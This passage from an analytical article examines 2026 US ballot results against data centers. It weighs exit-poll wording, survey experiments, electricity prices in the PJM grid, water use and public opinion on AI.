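Vote results also don't show why people voted as they did. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quoted a Texas organizer who thought rural voters were angry that politicians who closed their schools for lack of money were "giving billions to data centers". In the TrueDot.ai survey, 28% said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, compared with 23% who named the facilities. A Wilmington resident who voted to overrule the council could still like chatbots.

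### What 56% of voters meant

Whittaker also reported that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in how they voted. Lundry gives the same figure from NBC's exit poll, in which 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major". Lundry adds that the question was about votes for Congress.

News reports describe the subject of the question differently. Whittaker and Lundry write "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses "AI data centers". The *Wall Street Journal*, in a sentence Whittaker quotes, mentions only "data centers". The difference matters because a parent worried about children and chatbots could call "AI and data centers" a major factor without caring where companies build data centers.

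Voters could also give a high rating to as many issues as they liked. In the same poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran. A few days before the election, TrueDot.ai made voters choose their most important issue, and only 3% chose data centers.

TrueDot.ai also tested how much the form of the question matters. It asked a random half of its 1,952 respondents how strongly their vote depended on where candidates stood on data centers, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether the candidates' views on data centers had any influence at all, and only 33% said they did. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. The exit-poll figure is therefore good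 evidence that most voters had data centers or AI somewhere in mind, but weak evidence that either issue decided many votes.

The same exit poll gives firmer evidence of opposition. According to Lundry, NBC and CBS both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and the Associated Press reported about three-quarters. The three figures probably come from the same survey, because the networks and the Associated Press had agreed to share one that year, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) puts its size at about 80,000 voters. Opposition was 87% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans, so the Democrats' strong turnout can't account for the majority.

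### Electricity bills and water

Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who expected the share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Their effect on other people's bills varies by place. A large new customer can lower bills by helping to pay for existing power lines, but it can raise them if power plants are scarce or if the supplier builds new lines and charges everyone for them.

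Fear of higher electricity bills is reasonable in many places, but a new data center doesn't automatically raise them. Ryan Wiser and colleagues, also at the Berkeley laboratory, found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. But in PJM, the grid that serves about 65 million people from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, the independent market monitor blamed data centers for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers paid to keep enough power plants available in 2025–26. That is about $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago has also linked data centers to higher utility costs in rural communities.

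Water is mainly a local problem. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or around 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply. But a single site that uses 500,000 gallons a day, the threshold in Grove City, uses about as much as 6,000 people do at home. A small town with a limited supply has good reason to ask where that water will come from.

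### A rising score and a lost vote

The Monitor's environment score rose from −17 in August to −9 in October, a change barely large enough to be significant. Less than two weeks after Harris finished the October edition, voters sided against data centers almost everywhere the issue was on the ballot.

A score of −9 is still negative and could mean, for example, that 27% saw a positive effect and 36% a negative one. A longer comparison also suggests that concern has grown. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Opinion may have softened a little in the autumn after hardening for a year, or the Monitor's rise may be mostly due to chance.

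The community score is harder to reconcile with the votes. It was positive in every edition and reached +15 in October, while about three-quarters of voters opposed a data center in their community. But the Monitor covers effects so far, and most communities don't have an AI data center yet. Someone can report that AI hasn't harmed her town and still vote against a data center because she expects it to raise her bills.

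She can also vote against the data center and lose very little of what she likes about AI, because a chatbot works equally well whether its computers are in her county or three states away. CNBC's October poll suggests that some of Trump's most committed supporters take this position. Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home. If every town refused, AI companies would eventually run short of computers and users would notice, but each town's voters decide only for their own town.
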